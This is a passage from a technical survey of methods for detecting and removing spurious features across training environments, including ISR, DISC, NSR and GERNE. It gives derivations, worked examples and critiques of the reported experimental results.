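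To see why, take a direction $v$ with eigenvalue zero. The averages do not vary along $v$, so $v^\top B(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})=0$ for every pair of environments. If the differences between the spurious means cover all $d_s$ dimensions, this is possible only when $v^\top B=0$. Then

$$v^\top x=v^\top Az_c+v^\top Bz_e=v^\top Az_c$$

so the spurious features have no effect on what the classifier receives. The stable features all survive, because $[A,B]$ is invertible and no combination of them can lie inside the spurious subspace. After the projection, the inputs follow the same distribution in every environment, so ordinary training has nothing unstable left to use.

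The method needs $d_s$ independent differences between environment averages. Since $E$ averages give at most $E-1$ independent differences, it needs at least $d_s+1$ environments. The paper's formal condition is that no spurious mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. This is stricter than necessary, because more than $d_s+1$ environments can never satisfy it (own calculation), even though extra environments don't harm the method.

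ISR-Mean keeps the directions perpendicular to the spurious subspace, which may not point along the stable features. For example, if shape moves the input along $(1,1)$ and colour moves it along $(0,1)$, the method removes $(0,1)$ and keeps the first coordinate, which depends only on shape. ISR-Mean compares averages within one class, so the difference between classes does not contribute to the directions it removes.

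Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that IRM also needs $d_s+1$ environments in this model. An optimizer can also get stuck in a poor solution to IRM's objective. ISR-Mean needs only PCA and a linear classifier, and standard algorithms reliably find the best solution for each.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the first coordinate of the input is stable and the other two are spurious. In three environments, the average inputs for label $+1$ are $(1,2,0)$, $(1,0,2)$ and $(1,0,0)$. The averages for label $-1$ have the opposite signs. The table shows what ISR-Mean finds with different sets of environments (own calculation).

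| Environments | Directions in which the averages vary | What the classifier still receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $(0,1,-1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with eigenvalues 4/3 and 4/9 | The first coordinate |
| 1 and 3 | $(0,1,0)$ | The first and third coordinates |
| 1 and 2 | $(0,1,-1)$ | The first coordinate and the sum of the other two |

Comparing all three environments reveals the whole spurious subspace. Comparing only the first and third misses the third coordinate, so the classifier can still use it. Training doesn't favor using it here, because its mean is zero for both labels in both environments, but a small dataset might still contain a chance correlation with the label.

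Training on the first two environments is riskier. In both, the second and third coordinates add up to 2 on average for label $+1$ and to $-2$ for label $-1$. Their sum therefore looks like a stable feature, and it predicts the label better than the first coordinate, which is the real stable feature. If every coordinate has variance 1 and both labels are equally common, the resulting classifier weights all three coordinates equally. It is 96% accurate in the two training environments, 72% accurate in the third, and 28% accurate in a new environment with averages $\pm(1,-2,0)$. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would be 84% accurate in all of them (own calculations).

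With too few environments, more than $d_c$ eigenvalues are zero, and any choice of $d_c$ directions among them would be arbitrary. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends removing only the directions that vary and keeping the rest. In the linear Gaussian model, this never discards a stable feature, but it also keeps the spurious directions that don't vary across the training environments.

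### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov uses the spread of the examples around their class average. For label $+1$ in environment $e$, the covariance matrix of the inputs is

$$\Sigma_e=\sigma_c^2\,AA^\top+\sigma_e^2\,BB^\top$$

Subtracting the matrices of two environments cancels the stable part:

$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,BB^\top$$

The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of this difference, keeps the $d_c$ directions whose eigenvalues are closest to zero, and trains a linear classifier on them as before. A direction $v$ has eigenvalue zero exactly when $v^\top B=0$, the same condition as for ISR-Mean. According to Theorem 2, two environments with unlimited data are enough to obtain $h^*$ for any number of spurious features, provided that $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ differ.

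In the three-dimensional example, suppose the spurious coordinates have variance 1 in environment 1 and variance 4 in environment 2, while the stable coordinate has variance 1 in both. The difference between the covariance matrices has $0$, $-3$ and $-3$ on its diagonal, which reveals both spurious directions. ISR-Mean fails on this pair of environments.

ISR-Cov can work with two environments because the model gives every spurious feature the same variance, so a change in that variance reveals all of them. If only the second coordinate's variance changed, ISR-Cov would miss the third.

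ISR-Cov also cannot detect changes in the means alone. A yes-or-no feature that agrees with the label with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$ within a class. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.16, which ISR-Cov can detect. But a fall from 90% to 10% reverses the correlation with the label and leaves the variance at 0.09 in both environments (own calculation), so ISR-Cov would miss a feature that ISR-Mean would find easily.

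With limited data, measured variances also differ by chance. If each environment has 100 examples of a class, the measured variance of a stable feature typically differs by about 20% between two environments. With 5,000 examples, the difference is about 3% (own calculation). A spurious feature whose variance changes by less than that is hard to tell from a stable one. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the subtraction for several pairs of environments and averaged the resulting subspaces.

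### The 2022 experiments on synthetic data

The first tests used artificial data with five stable and five spurious features, two to ten environments, and 10,000 examples per environment. At test time, the researchers shuffled the spurious features among the examples so that they no longer predicted the label. The oracle was the best classifier that used only the stable features.

When only the means of the spurious features changed between environments, ISR-Mean matched the oracle once it had six environments, as Theorem 1 predicts for $d_s=5$. IRM and the other methods needed more. Wang and colleagues then modified the data so that the variances changed too. ISR-Cov matched the oracle with two environments, and the other methods performed about as before. In a third test, modelled on cows and camels with changing backgrounds, both versions of ISR needed only a few environments.

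These results confirm the theorems on data that closely follow their assumptions. Photographs and text do not follow those assumptions closely, so the next experiments applied ISR to the features inside trained neural networks.

### The 2022 experiments on birds, faces and sentences

Wang and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, using ERM, reweighting (which gives rare groups more weight) or group DRO. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. After training, they extracted features from the hidden layers and replaced each network's last layer with a classifier from ISR.

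| Worst-group accuracy in 2022 | Original classifier | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.93% | 76.10% | 82.46% |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 87.69% | 88.02% | 88.67% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.79% | 90.42% | 91.00% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.39% | 55.39% | 79.73% |
| CelebA, reweighting | 84.44% | 90.08% | 88.84% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 88.22% | 90.95% | 90.38% |
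| MultiNLI, ERM | 65.95% | 72.60% | 74.21% |
| MultiNLI, reweighting | 64.73% | 67.87% | 66.34% |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 78.43% | 78.95% | 78.91% |

ISR helped the ERM networks most. Applied to networks trained with group DRO, it changed the result by about half a point or less on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and added two to three points on CelebA. Group DRO alone was better than ERM with either version of ISR on all three datasets. ISR's advantage is that it takes little compute, since it does not require retraining the network.

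The improvement in worst-group accuracy sometimes came with lower average accuracy. On CelebA, ISR-Cov lowered the ERM network's average accuracy from 95.12% to 90.12%. ISR-Mean's gain on the same network is uncertain because its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points over ten runs.

Each dataset had only two environments, so ISR-Mean could find only one spurious direction. For ISR-Cov, the researchers tuned the number of spurious directions, which may explain why it did so much better on the ERM networks. They also departed from the algorithms by first reducing the number of features with PCA, and by shrinking the features along the spurious directions instead of deleting them.

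ISR-Mean also did better than ISR-Cov in another Waterbirds test, which used features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. An ordinary linear classifier on these features had a worst-group accuracy of 52.96%. ISR-Mean raised it to 71.75%, and ISR-Cov to only 55.76%. When training also gave rare groups more weight, worst-group accuracy was 82.51% for the ordinary classifier, 85.13% for ISR-Mean and 83.33% for ISR-Cov.

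### Environments that name the spurious feature

In all these tests on real datasets, the spurious attribute defined the environments. On Waterbirds, one environment contained birds over water and the other birds over land. On CelebA, the environments were men and women, and on MultiNLI they were examples with and without negation words.

ISR-Mean then subtracts, for instance, the average features of waterbirds over land from those of waterbirds over water. This estimates the background direction using background labels, much as Deng and colleagues' penalty relied on gender labels. The experiments therefore show that removing a known spurious feature from a trained network can help, but not that ISR can discover an unlabeled one.

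The background direction would be harder to find if the environments differed less. Suppose that 90% of the waterbird photographs in one environment have water backgrounds, compared with 80% in the other. The class averages still differ between the environments along the background direction, but only a tenth as much as when the environments separate the backgrounds completely. Estimating the direction equally well would take roughly 100 times as many photographs (own calculation).

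Any other difference between the environments would also move the averages. For CelebA, Bao and colleagues used younger and older faces as the two environments. With these environments, ISR-Mean would find a single direction that mixed signs of age with any change in the share of men. If the signs of age were stronger, the method would mostly remove age and leave most of the information about gender.

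Wang and colleagues also tested how many environment labels the method needs. With labels for a random 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean raised the ERM networks' worst-group accuracy to 73.4%, most of the gain it achieved with all the labels. ISR-Cov reached 80.9% with half of the labels. The method can therefore work with fewer labels, but someone must still identify the background in each labeled image.

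### More than two classes

The 2022 model gives the two classes mirror-image averages, so the second class adds no information about the spurious subspace. In 2023, Wang and colleagues dropped this restriction and allowed $k$ classes, each with its own averages. Their ISR-Multiclass algorithm applies PCA to each class separately and then combines the directions. Each class contributes up to $E-1$ directions, so the method can find all $d_s$ if

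$$(E-1)\,k\ge d_s,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad E\ge\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$$

In the three-dimensional example, the first two environments give only the direction $(0,1,-1)$, because the averages for label $-1$ mirror those for label $+1$. If the averages for label $-1$ were $(-1,0,0)$ and $(-1,2,2)$, that class would add the direction $(0,1,1)$, and two environments would be enough to find the whole spurious subspace (own calculation).

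The theorem's formal condition concerns the dimensions spanned by the averages, so it allows classes that repeat each other's information. The original mirror-image averages satisfy it, even though one direction goes undetected (own calculation). The condition should instead apply to the differences between environments within each class.

Synthetic tests with five spurious features and two to seven classes roughly matched the predicted numbers of environments. The researchers also used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, with environments again defined by colour. Each digit usually had its own colour during training but a random colour during testing. ISR-Multiclass raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.20% to 78.50%, and that of an IRM network from 73.85% to 82.01%. An oracle reached 99.03%, so a large part of the accuracy loss remained.

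### Regression

When the task is to predict a number, there are no classes to average over. Wang and colleagues proposed a different model for this case, in which the stable features determine the target and the spurious features depend on the stable ones in a way that varies with the environment:

$$y=w_c^\top z_c+b_c,\qquad z_e=W^e z_c+b_e$$

The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, so ISR-Regression can use the average of all inputs in each environment where ISR-Mean uses the class average. It applies PCA to these averages and needs $d_s+1$ environments.

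One test was to predict how far an image of a piece of clothing had been rotated. Redder images tended to have larger rotations in training but not in testing. ISR-Regression lowered an ERM network's average error from 0.262 to 0.247, about a tenth of the way to the oracle's 0.112. Another test was to predict law students' undergraduate grades from data in which grades correlated with gender. For the gender whose grades were predicted less accurately, ISR-Regression raised the share of variance that an ERM network explained from 0.163 to 0.193, compared with 0.299 for an oracle trained on the test data.

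The environments in these tests do not fit the model, which may partly explain the small gains. The researchers grouped the clothing images by redness, and redder images had larger rotations, so the average rotation differed between environments. In the law school data, average grades differed between the genders. In both cases, the averages of features that truly predict the target can differ between environments, and ISR-Regression may remove these features as spurious.

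### Subtracting covariances in a more general model

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) developed a covariance subtraction much like ISR-Cov at about the same time, in *Iterative Feature Matching*. In their model, each environment has its own covariance matrix for the spurious features, made up of an arbitrary part and a random part, so the features need not all have the same variance. The difference between two such matrices almost certainly involves every spurious direction, so two environments are again enough in theory.

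The researchers put this algorithm in an appendix and described it as "extremely brittle", because it relies heavily on the data model and does not extend to other settings. Their main method uses more environments but searches directly for features whose distribution matches across them. It divides the environments into small groups and works in rounds:

1. Take a new group of environments and find the largest set of directions along which the covariances within each class match across that group.
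2. Project the data onto those directions, which removes the others.
3. Repeat with the next group until only as many directions remain as there are stable features.

Some spurious directions may match by coincidence in one group of environments, but they are unlikely to match again in the next group. With high probability, each round removes at least a fixed share of the remaining spurious directions, so the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$. The method keeps the largest matching set in each round to avoid losing stable features.

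The full method worked best on artificial data with 3 stable and 32 spurious features. For images, Chen and colleagues added a row of noise to handwritten digits. The noise had an average pattern that depended on the digit and was the same in all 12 training environments, but its covariance changed. ISR-Mean would detect nothing in such data because the averages do not vary between environments.

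The matching rounds do not optimize for predicting the labels, so on these images they would not have extracted features that distinguish the digits. The researchers instead tested a variant that matches features while training the classifier. In a network with three successively narrower layers, ERM reached 56.0% accuracy, matching at the last layer reached 65.2%, and matching at every layer reached 77.9%. When all three layers had the same width, matching at the last layer reached 67.2% and matching at every layer 70.4%. The larger gain from matching at every layer in the narrowing network fits the idea of discarding directions step by step. The researchers chose the settings by test accuracy, so all these figures are probably somewhat too high.

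### Telling spurious features apart

ISR finds the spurious subspace as a whole, which is enough to remove it. To use some of the features in it, or to understand what they are, one would have to separate them. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when changes in variance make this possible. It uses "style" to mean features that vary with the environment, such as lighting or habitat.

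In their model, the stable features and the noise have the same covariance in every environment, while each style feature has its own sequence of variances. The variance profile of style feature $m$ records how its variance $\lambda_{em}$ in each environment compares with its variance in the first:

$$\rho_m=\left(\frac{\lambda_{2m}}{\lambda_{1m}},\dots,\frac{\lambda_{Em}}{\lambda_{1m}}\right)$$

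Theorem 1 in the paper shows when a linear transformation can separate the style features. If the transformation keeps all the style information, its components are uncorrelated in every environment, and no two style features have the same profile, then each component corresponds to exactly one style feature, up to order and scale.

Features with the same profile cannot be separated in this way. Suppose that lighting and habitat both have variances 1, 2 and 4 in three places, while blur has variances 1, 3 and 1. Blur has its own profile, but the sum and difference of lighting and habitat, suitably scaled, also have variances 1, 2 and 4 and are uncorrelated in all three places (own calculation). The covariances therefore determine the two-dimensional subspace that contains lighting and habitat, but not which pair of features in it is the original. In the model behind ISR-Cov, all spurious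 features have the same profile, so their variances cannot distinguish them from one another.

Even with different profiles, the recovered style components may contain some of the stable features. Ruling this out requires further conditions, including that the average style within an environment does not depend on the label. The background violates this condition if camels stand on sand more often than cows do. The guarantee that style and stable features are fully separated therefore does not cover the typical spurious feature, whose average differs between labels.

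The working method, LADDER, trains two neural encoders instead of computing variance profiles. One encoder extracts features that predict the label, and the other extracts style. LADDER also fits a separate classifier in each training environment. Given unlabelled data from a new environment, it compares the distribution of styles there with those in training and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar environments. Style affects only the weights of the classifiers and is not an input to any of them. This can help when the relation between the stable-looking features and the label differs between environments, because no single rule that ignores style would then be correct in all of them.

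Jiang and colleagues tested LADDER on satellite images from different years and on wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

| Test accuracy | Satellite images | Wildlife photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.68% | 42.26% |
| LADDER's classifiers with equal weights | 49.65% | 44.42% |
| LADDER | 50.19% | 61.71% |

Weighting by style added half a point on the satellite images but 17 points on the wildlife photographs, where the method could compare each new camera location with those in training. The gain was mostly on common species. On a measure that counts all 182 species equally, LADDER scored 11.61%, about the same as ERM's 11.23%. ARM-CML, another method that adapts to unlabelled data, scored 14.74%.

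## Comparing a model's sensitivities and gradients across environments

Another way to find unstable features is to compare how the model itself behaves in different environments. The averages and covariances of features describe the data, but they don't show whether a trained classifier uses a feature, and the directions they reveal are unlabeled. If training on photographs from one country would make a classifier rely much more on grass to recognize cows, while training on photographs from another would not, that difference is evidence that grass is an unstable feature.

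DISC compares a model's sensitivities across environments during training and names each suspicious feature. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) tests a model after training. GERNE uses the difference between two gradients to steer training, without identifying the feature that causes the difference.

### DISC's concept bank

DISC, the method introduced in *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), starts with a bank of concepts that might be spurious. The researchers listed 224 concepts, such as "bed", "forest", "stripes" and "redness", and used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 200 pictures of each. For each dataset they kept only the plausible categories, which for photographs of skin were colours and textures.

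A network's representation of a concept is found by training a linear classifier to separate 150 pictures of the concept from 150 pictures of other concepts, using their features in the network's last hidden layer. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept vector, $v_i$ for concept $i$. The more an image's features point in that direction, the more of the concept the image is supposed to contain.

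Concept vectors can also pick up spurious correlations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that vectors obtained this way often separate the pictures accurately but rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. For example, if most generated pictures of beds show bedrooms, the "bed" vector may partly represent curtains and lamps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generated images have biases, but found these images cleaner than an existing collection of real ones, in which pictures of trees often included people.

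### Concept sensitivity

DISC does not need environment labels. It trains a network by ERM, then uses the network's features and predictions to divide each class's images into two or three clusters. Each environment $G_j$ combines one cluster from every class. Clusters from different classes, such as cats and dogs, have no natural pairing, so DISC reshuffles the combinations throughout training.

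For each environment, it computes how training on that environment alone would change the last layer's weights $\omega$:

$$M_j=-\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim G_j}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

$M_j$ has one row per class, so $v_iM_j^\top$ contains one number per class, which measures how strongly the change would tie concept $i$ to that class. Let $y_i'$ be the class with the highest total over all environments. The concept sensitivity is the variance of that class's number across environments:

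$$S_i=\mathrm{Var}_j\big[(v_iM_j^\top)_{y_i'}\big],\qquad y_i'=\arg\max_y\sum_j (v_iM_j^\top)_y$$

The published definition of $M_j$ lacks the minus sign, although the paper's proof uses it. The sign doesn't affect the variance, but without it the second formula would select a class that training pushes away from the concept.

Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that the classifier still gives every photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat. Indoors, 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs appear with a bed. Outdoors there are no beds. The bed concept is 1 when a bed is present and 0 otherwise, so its number for "cat" is 0.15 indoors and 0 outdoors, which gives a variance of 0.0056 across the two environments. A concept that is 1 for every cat and 0 for every dog has the number 0.25 in both environments, so its variance is zero (own calculations).

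Sensitivity also changes when a useful concept merely becomes rarer. Suppose every cat photograph shows the cat's face in one environment, but only half do in the other, and no dog photograph shows a cat's face in either. The sensitivities are then 0.25 and 0.125, and their variance is 0.0039, about 70% of the variance for the bed (own calculation). DISC would therefore treat the cat's face as fairly suspicious, even though it indicates a cat in both environments.

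### Mixing concepts into the other classes

After finding that "bed" is a sensitive concept for cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into photographs of dogs and keeps the label "dog":

$$X'=\lambda X+(1-\lambda)X_{\text{concept}},\qquad Y'=Y$$

DISC draws $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, with an average of one half, and chooses concept pictures in proportion to their sensitivity. As beds become common in pictures of dogs too, they predict "cat" less well. DISC recomputes the sensitivities in every epoch (one pass through the training data), because a network that stops using one spurious feature may start using another.

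Wu and colleagues prove that DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified model, where each spurious concept occurs in only one class and its frequency varies enough between environments. They do not prove that the final classifier ignores the spurious concepts. Like TOFU, DISC needs some counterexamples in the data, such as cats without a bed.

### The 2023 results

The experiments covered four image datasets. In the version of MetaShift used, the training cats appear with sofas or beds and the training dogs with benches or bicycles, while all the test animals appear with shelves. FMoW contains satellite images from five world regions. The experiments measured performance on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs, by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion.

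| Result in 2023 | ERM | Group DRO | DISC with randomly chosen concepts | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, worst-group accuracy | 62.1% | 66.0% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 63.7% | 90.6% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 32.3% | 30.8% | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| ISIC, AUROC | 36.4% | 36.4% | 49.3% | 55.1% |

DISC scored higher than the twelve other methods on every dataset except Waterbirds, where group DRO did better. On Waterbirds, DISC also gave extra weight to the rare groups, which required group labels. The ISIC test sets reverse the correlations in the training sets, so ERM scored below the 50% expected from guessing. DISC was the only method above 50%, but its score of 55.1% is still too low to be of much use to a doctor.

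The column with random concepts separates the effect of blending in pictures from that of choosing the right ones. On ISIC, random concepts provide about two thirds of DISC's gain over ERM, and on Waterbirds almost nine tenths (own calculation), although the extra weight on rare groups probably contributed there. Most or all of the gain on MetaShift and FMoW depends on the choice of concepts, so these two datasets give better evidence that concept sensitivity measures something relevant.

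On ISIC, the most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which seem to correspond to three of the known spurious features, gel bubbles, rulers and ink. The concept bank contained no rulers, so "stripes" apparently took their place. When Wu and colleagues removed "sofa" and "bed" from the bank for MetaShift, "fireplace" and "bedrooms" became the top-ranked concepts for cats, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

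More recent methods don't need a fixed list of concepts. *S²COPE* (2026) generates concept names from the images themselves. On ISIC images, these included "green circular patch", which describes the coloured stickers that often accompany benign lesions. The researchers used labels for the stickers to decide which groups of concepts to filter out, then retrained the classifier on the remaining images. Inserting a sticker into a photograph of a lesion that the classifier had recognized as malignant caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% afterwards, so the classifier still relied heavily on the stickers.

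In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) search for concepts in a trained model without naming them in advance. They split the model's features into recurring visual components and calculate how the features of a misclassified image would have to change to correct the error. If correcting waterbirds mistaken for landbirds usually adds a component that represents the sea, and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds usually removes it, they suspect that the component is spurious. Suppressing the suspected components raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining. But the method compares mistakes within one dataset, not across environments, and has to assume that the mistakes come mainly from the spurious feature.

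### Testing a finished model with NSR

In *From Training to Deployment*, Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 88% accuracy at the hospital where it was trained and 62% at another. Retraining may not be possible, so they propose a test that needs only the model's outputs, the inputs from several environments and the environment labels.

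The test replaces one feature at a time. Let $\hat f$ be the model, and choose one environment as the reference. For an example $x$ from another environment $e$, replace the value of feature $j$ with a value $x_j'$ drawn from the reference environment, and leave the other features unchanged. The average change in the output is the model's sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)=\mathbb E\big[\,|\hat f(x_{-j},x_j')-\hat f(x)|\,\big]$$

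The NSR compares the sensitivities from all environments other than the reference:

$$\mathrm{NSR}_j=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{e\neq \mathrm{ref}}\big[\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)\big]}{\big(\mathrm{Mean}_{e\neq \mathrm{ref}}\big[\mathrm{CSR}_j(e)\big]\big)^2}$$

The ratio is zero for a feature if the model is equally sensitive to it in every environment. Dividing by the squared mean puts features with large and small effects on the same scale.

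The identification theorem assumes that the stable features follow the same normal distribution in every environment and determine the outcome, apart from noise. The spurious features depend on the stable ones, plus noise and a shift $\beta_e$ that moves all of them by the same amount in environment $e$. The model must be linear, with a weight other than zero on every feature. If the distances $|\beta_e-\beta_{\mathrm{ref}}|$ are not all equal, then

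$$\mathrm{NSR}_j=0 \iff \text{feature } j \text{ is stable}$$

The proof is short. In a linear model, replacing $x_j$ with $x_j'$ changes the output by $\hat w_j(x_j'-x_j)$, so the sensitivity is $|\hat w_j|$ times the average distance between a value from the environment and one from the reference. The weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and cancels. For a stable feature, the average distance is the same everywhere. For a spurious feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a shift of $a$ from the reference, it is

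$$\delta(a)=\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{\pi}}\;e^{-a^2/(4\sigma^2)}+a\,\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\Big)$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. This distance grows with $a$, so unequal shifts give unequal sensitivities.

### A worked example of the ratio and its failures

The table applies the formula to three environments, with the first as the reference. Each feature has a weight of 1 and unit noise ($\sigma=1$), except that the mixed feature is the average of two independent unit-noise features, one stable and one spurious. The variance is the population variance. All values were calculated for this report.

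| Feature | Shifts | Sensitivities | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, with a fixed distribution | 0, 0, 0 | 1.13 and 1.13 | 0 |
| Spurious | 0, 1, −0.4 | 1.40 and 1.17 | 0.0077 |
| Spurious, equal distances | 0, 1, −1 | 1.40 and 1.40 | 0 |
| Spurious, weak shifts | 0, 0.1, −0.04 | 1.131 and 1.129 | 0.0000011 |
| Half stable, half spurious | 0, 1, −0.4 in the spurious half | 0.90 and 0.81 | 0.0023 |
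| Stable, with a moving distribution | 0, 1, −0.4 | 1.40 and 1.17 | 0.0077 |

With shifts of 1 and −1, the feature moves equally far from the reference in opposite directions. The formula uses only distances, so it can't distinguish the two shifts. Choosing the second environment as the reference avoids this, because the distances are then 1 and 2. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest trying every reference and keeping the highest ratio. With only two environments, no choice of reference helps, because there is only one sensitivity and nothing to compare it with. IRM and NSR can each detect some patterns of shifts that the other misses.

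Weak shifts are harder to detect. For small shifts, the ratio falls with the fourth power of their size, and in this example, making the shifts ten times smaller makes the ratio about 7,000 times smaller. In the paper's simulations, chance variation alone gave stable features ratios of 0.0001 to 0.0003, far above the ratio for the weak shifts in the table.

Mixing in a stable feature similarly reduces the ratio. In the example, an equal mixture reduces it to about 30%, not to one sixteenth as Vlontzos and colleagues state, because averaging two independent features also reduces the noise. Their fourth-power rule applies when the feature is almost entirely stable.

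The last row shows the most serious failure, which NSR shares with ISR-Mean. A stable feature whose distribution shifts between environments gets exactly the same ratio as a spurious one, so NSR may mark age as spurious if one hospital treats older patients than another. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend NSR only when the environments differ mainly in their spurious features, for example because their instruments are calibrated differently.

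In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, NSR separated stable from spurious features perfectly with shifts of 0, 1 and −0.4 (an AUROC of 1, where 0.5 is chance). It scored 0.5 with two environments. With equal distances, it scored 0.58 for moderate shifts and 0.32 for larger ones. Scores can fall below chance because a large shift raises the average sensitivity, so random variation is smaller relative to that average and the spurious feature looks more stable than the stable ones.

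### A test that does not use the labels

For a linear model, the weight on feature $j$ cancels out of the ratio. The labels affect the ratio only through this weight, so the ratio depends only on the distribution of feature $j$ in each environment. NSR therefore detects features whose distribution changes between environments, whether or not their relation to the label changes.

In the readmission example, the model relies on the day of the week because the first hospital concentrated severe cases at weekends. If all the hospitals admit similar numbers of patients on each day, the distribution of days is the same, and a linear model's NSR for that feature is zero even though the model relies on it. The same happens with colour in Colored MNIST, where red and green are about equally common in every environment even though their relation to the label changes (own calculations).

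The ratio also doesn't measure how much a model relies on a feature, since a weight of 0.001 gives the same result as a weight of 100. Vlontzos and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it reveals spurious features even when their weights are small. But in the theorem's data model, the stable features contain all the information in the inputs about the outcome, so least-squares training with unlimited data would give every spurious feature a weight of exactly zero (own calculation). The small weights that remain with limited data are chance errors, and NSR flags them as strongly as real reliance.

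A method needs labels to detect changes in how features relate to the label. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) uses them in a method called SGShift. In partly simulated data with 500 features and 1,000 examples in each of two environments, SGShift identified the features behind such changes with an AUROC above 0.8.

### Bicycles and wine

Vlontzos and colleagues tested NSR on two years of bicycle-sharing data, which they divided into five environments by month. They used earlier research to classify 12 features as causal or non-causal. Eight counted as causal, including temperature, humidity and hour of day. The other four were season, month, weekday and year. They then checked how many of the seven features with the most stable sensitivities were causal.

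| | Bicycles: precision among the top seven | Bicycles: AUROC | Wine: precision among the top seven | Wine: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR, linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| NSR, SHAP | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| NSR, permutation | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| NSR, combined ranking | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Random choice (own calculation) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

SHAP divides each prediction among the features, and permutation measures the effect of shuffling a feature's values. The best precision on the bicycle data is 0.75, only slightly better than the 0.67 expected from random choice, because two thirds of the features count as causal. That is an average of 5.25 causal features among the top seven, compared with 4.67 for random choice (own calculation). Vlontzos and colleagues describe the result as six of the eight causal features, which would require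 a precision of 0.86. They also note that NSR beat LASSO, a standard method for selecting features, by 17 points, but LASSO's precision of 0.58 is worse than random choice.

A separate significance test reportedly classifies 10 of the 12 features correctly, with four false negatives and no false positives. These figures are inconsistent, because four errors would leave only eight correct. The test presumes that a feature is stable unless the data indicate otherwise, so a false negative should be a spurious feature that it missed. Only four of the 12 features are spurious, so the test may not have flagged any features.

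The data also violate the method's main assumption. Temperature counts as causal, but its average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments, so NSR should mark it as spurious. Weekdays, which count as spurious, are almost equally common in every part of the year, so NSR should mark them as stable. Month is used both as a feature and to define the environments, so it necessarily differs between them. The permutation variant also trained a separate random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) in each environment, so its score does not test a single finished model.

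The task on the wine data was to predict quality from 11 chemical and physical measurements, six of which counted as causal. The environments were defined by wine type and density. No variant had a precision much above the 0.55 expected by chance, and three of the four had an AUROC below 0.5. Vlontzos and colleagues attribute this to small environments, some with only 425 wines. The results on these two datasets provide little evidence that NSR can identify spurious features outside simulations.

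### Extrapolating between two gradients

GERNE reduces reliance on a spurious feature without working out how the network represents it. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, draw two batches of examples at each training step. The biased batch contains the spurious feature as often in each class as the full dataset does. In the less biased batch, its values are more evenly balanced. With $\mathcal L_b$ and $\mathcal L_{lb}$ for the average losses on the two batches, the method updates the network's parameters $\theta$ by

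$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big[\nabla\mathcal L_{lb}+\beta\,(\nabla\mathcal L_{lb}-\nabla\mathcal L_b)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The difference in brackets is the effect of making the batch less biased. The extrapolation factor $\beta$ determines how much further to go in the same direction.

Suppose a classifier has two weights, one for shape and one for colour, and both start at zero. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of examples in both batches, while colour agrees in 90% of the biased batch and 70% of the less biased one. With features and labels coded as +1 or −1 and the logistic loss, which is standard for two classes, the first training step changes the weights in these proportions (own calculation):

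| Extrapolation factor | Change in the shape weight | Change in the colour weight | Equivalent agreement of colour with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (biased batch only) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 90% |
| 0 (less biased batch only) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 40% |

At $\beta=1$, the influence of colour cancels and only the shape weight grows. When $\beta>1$, training pushes the classifier to use colour in the opposite way.

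The last column gives the single batch that would produce the same step on average. If a share $\alpha$ of a class has a given value of the spurious feature, the feature has $A$ possible values, and $c$ measures how far the less biased batch moves towards balance, the equivalent share is

$$\alpha+c\,(\beta+1)\Big(\frac1A-\alpha\Big)$$

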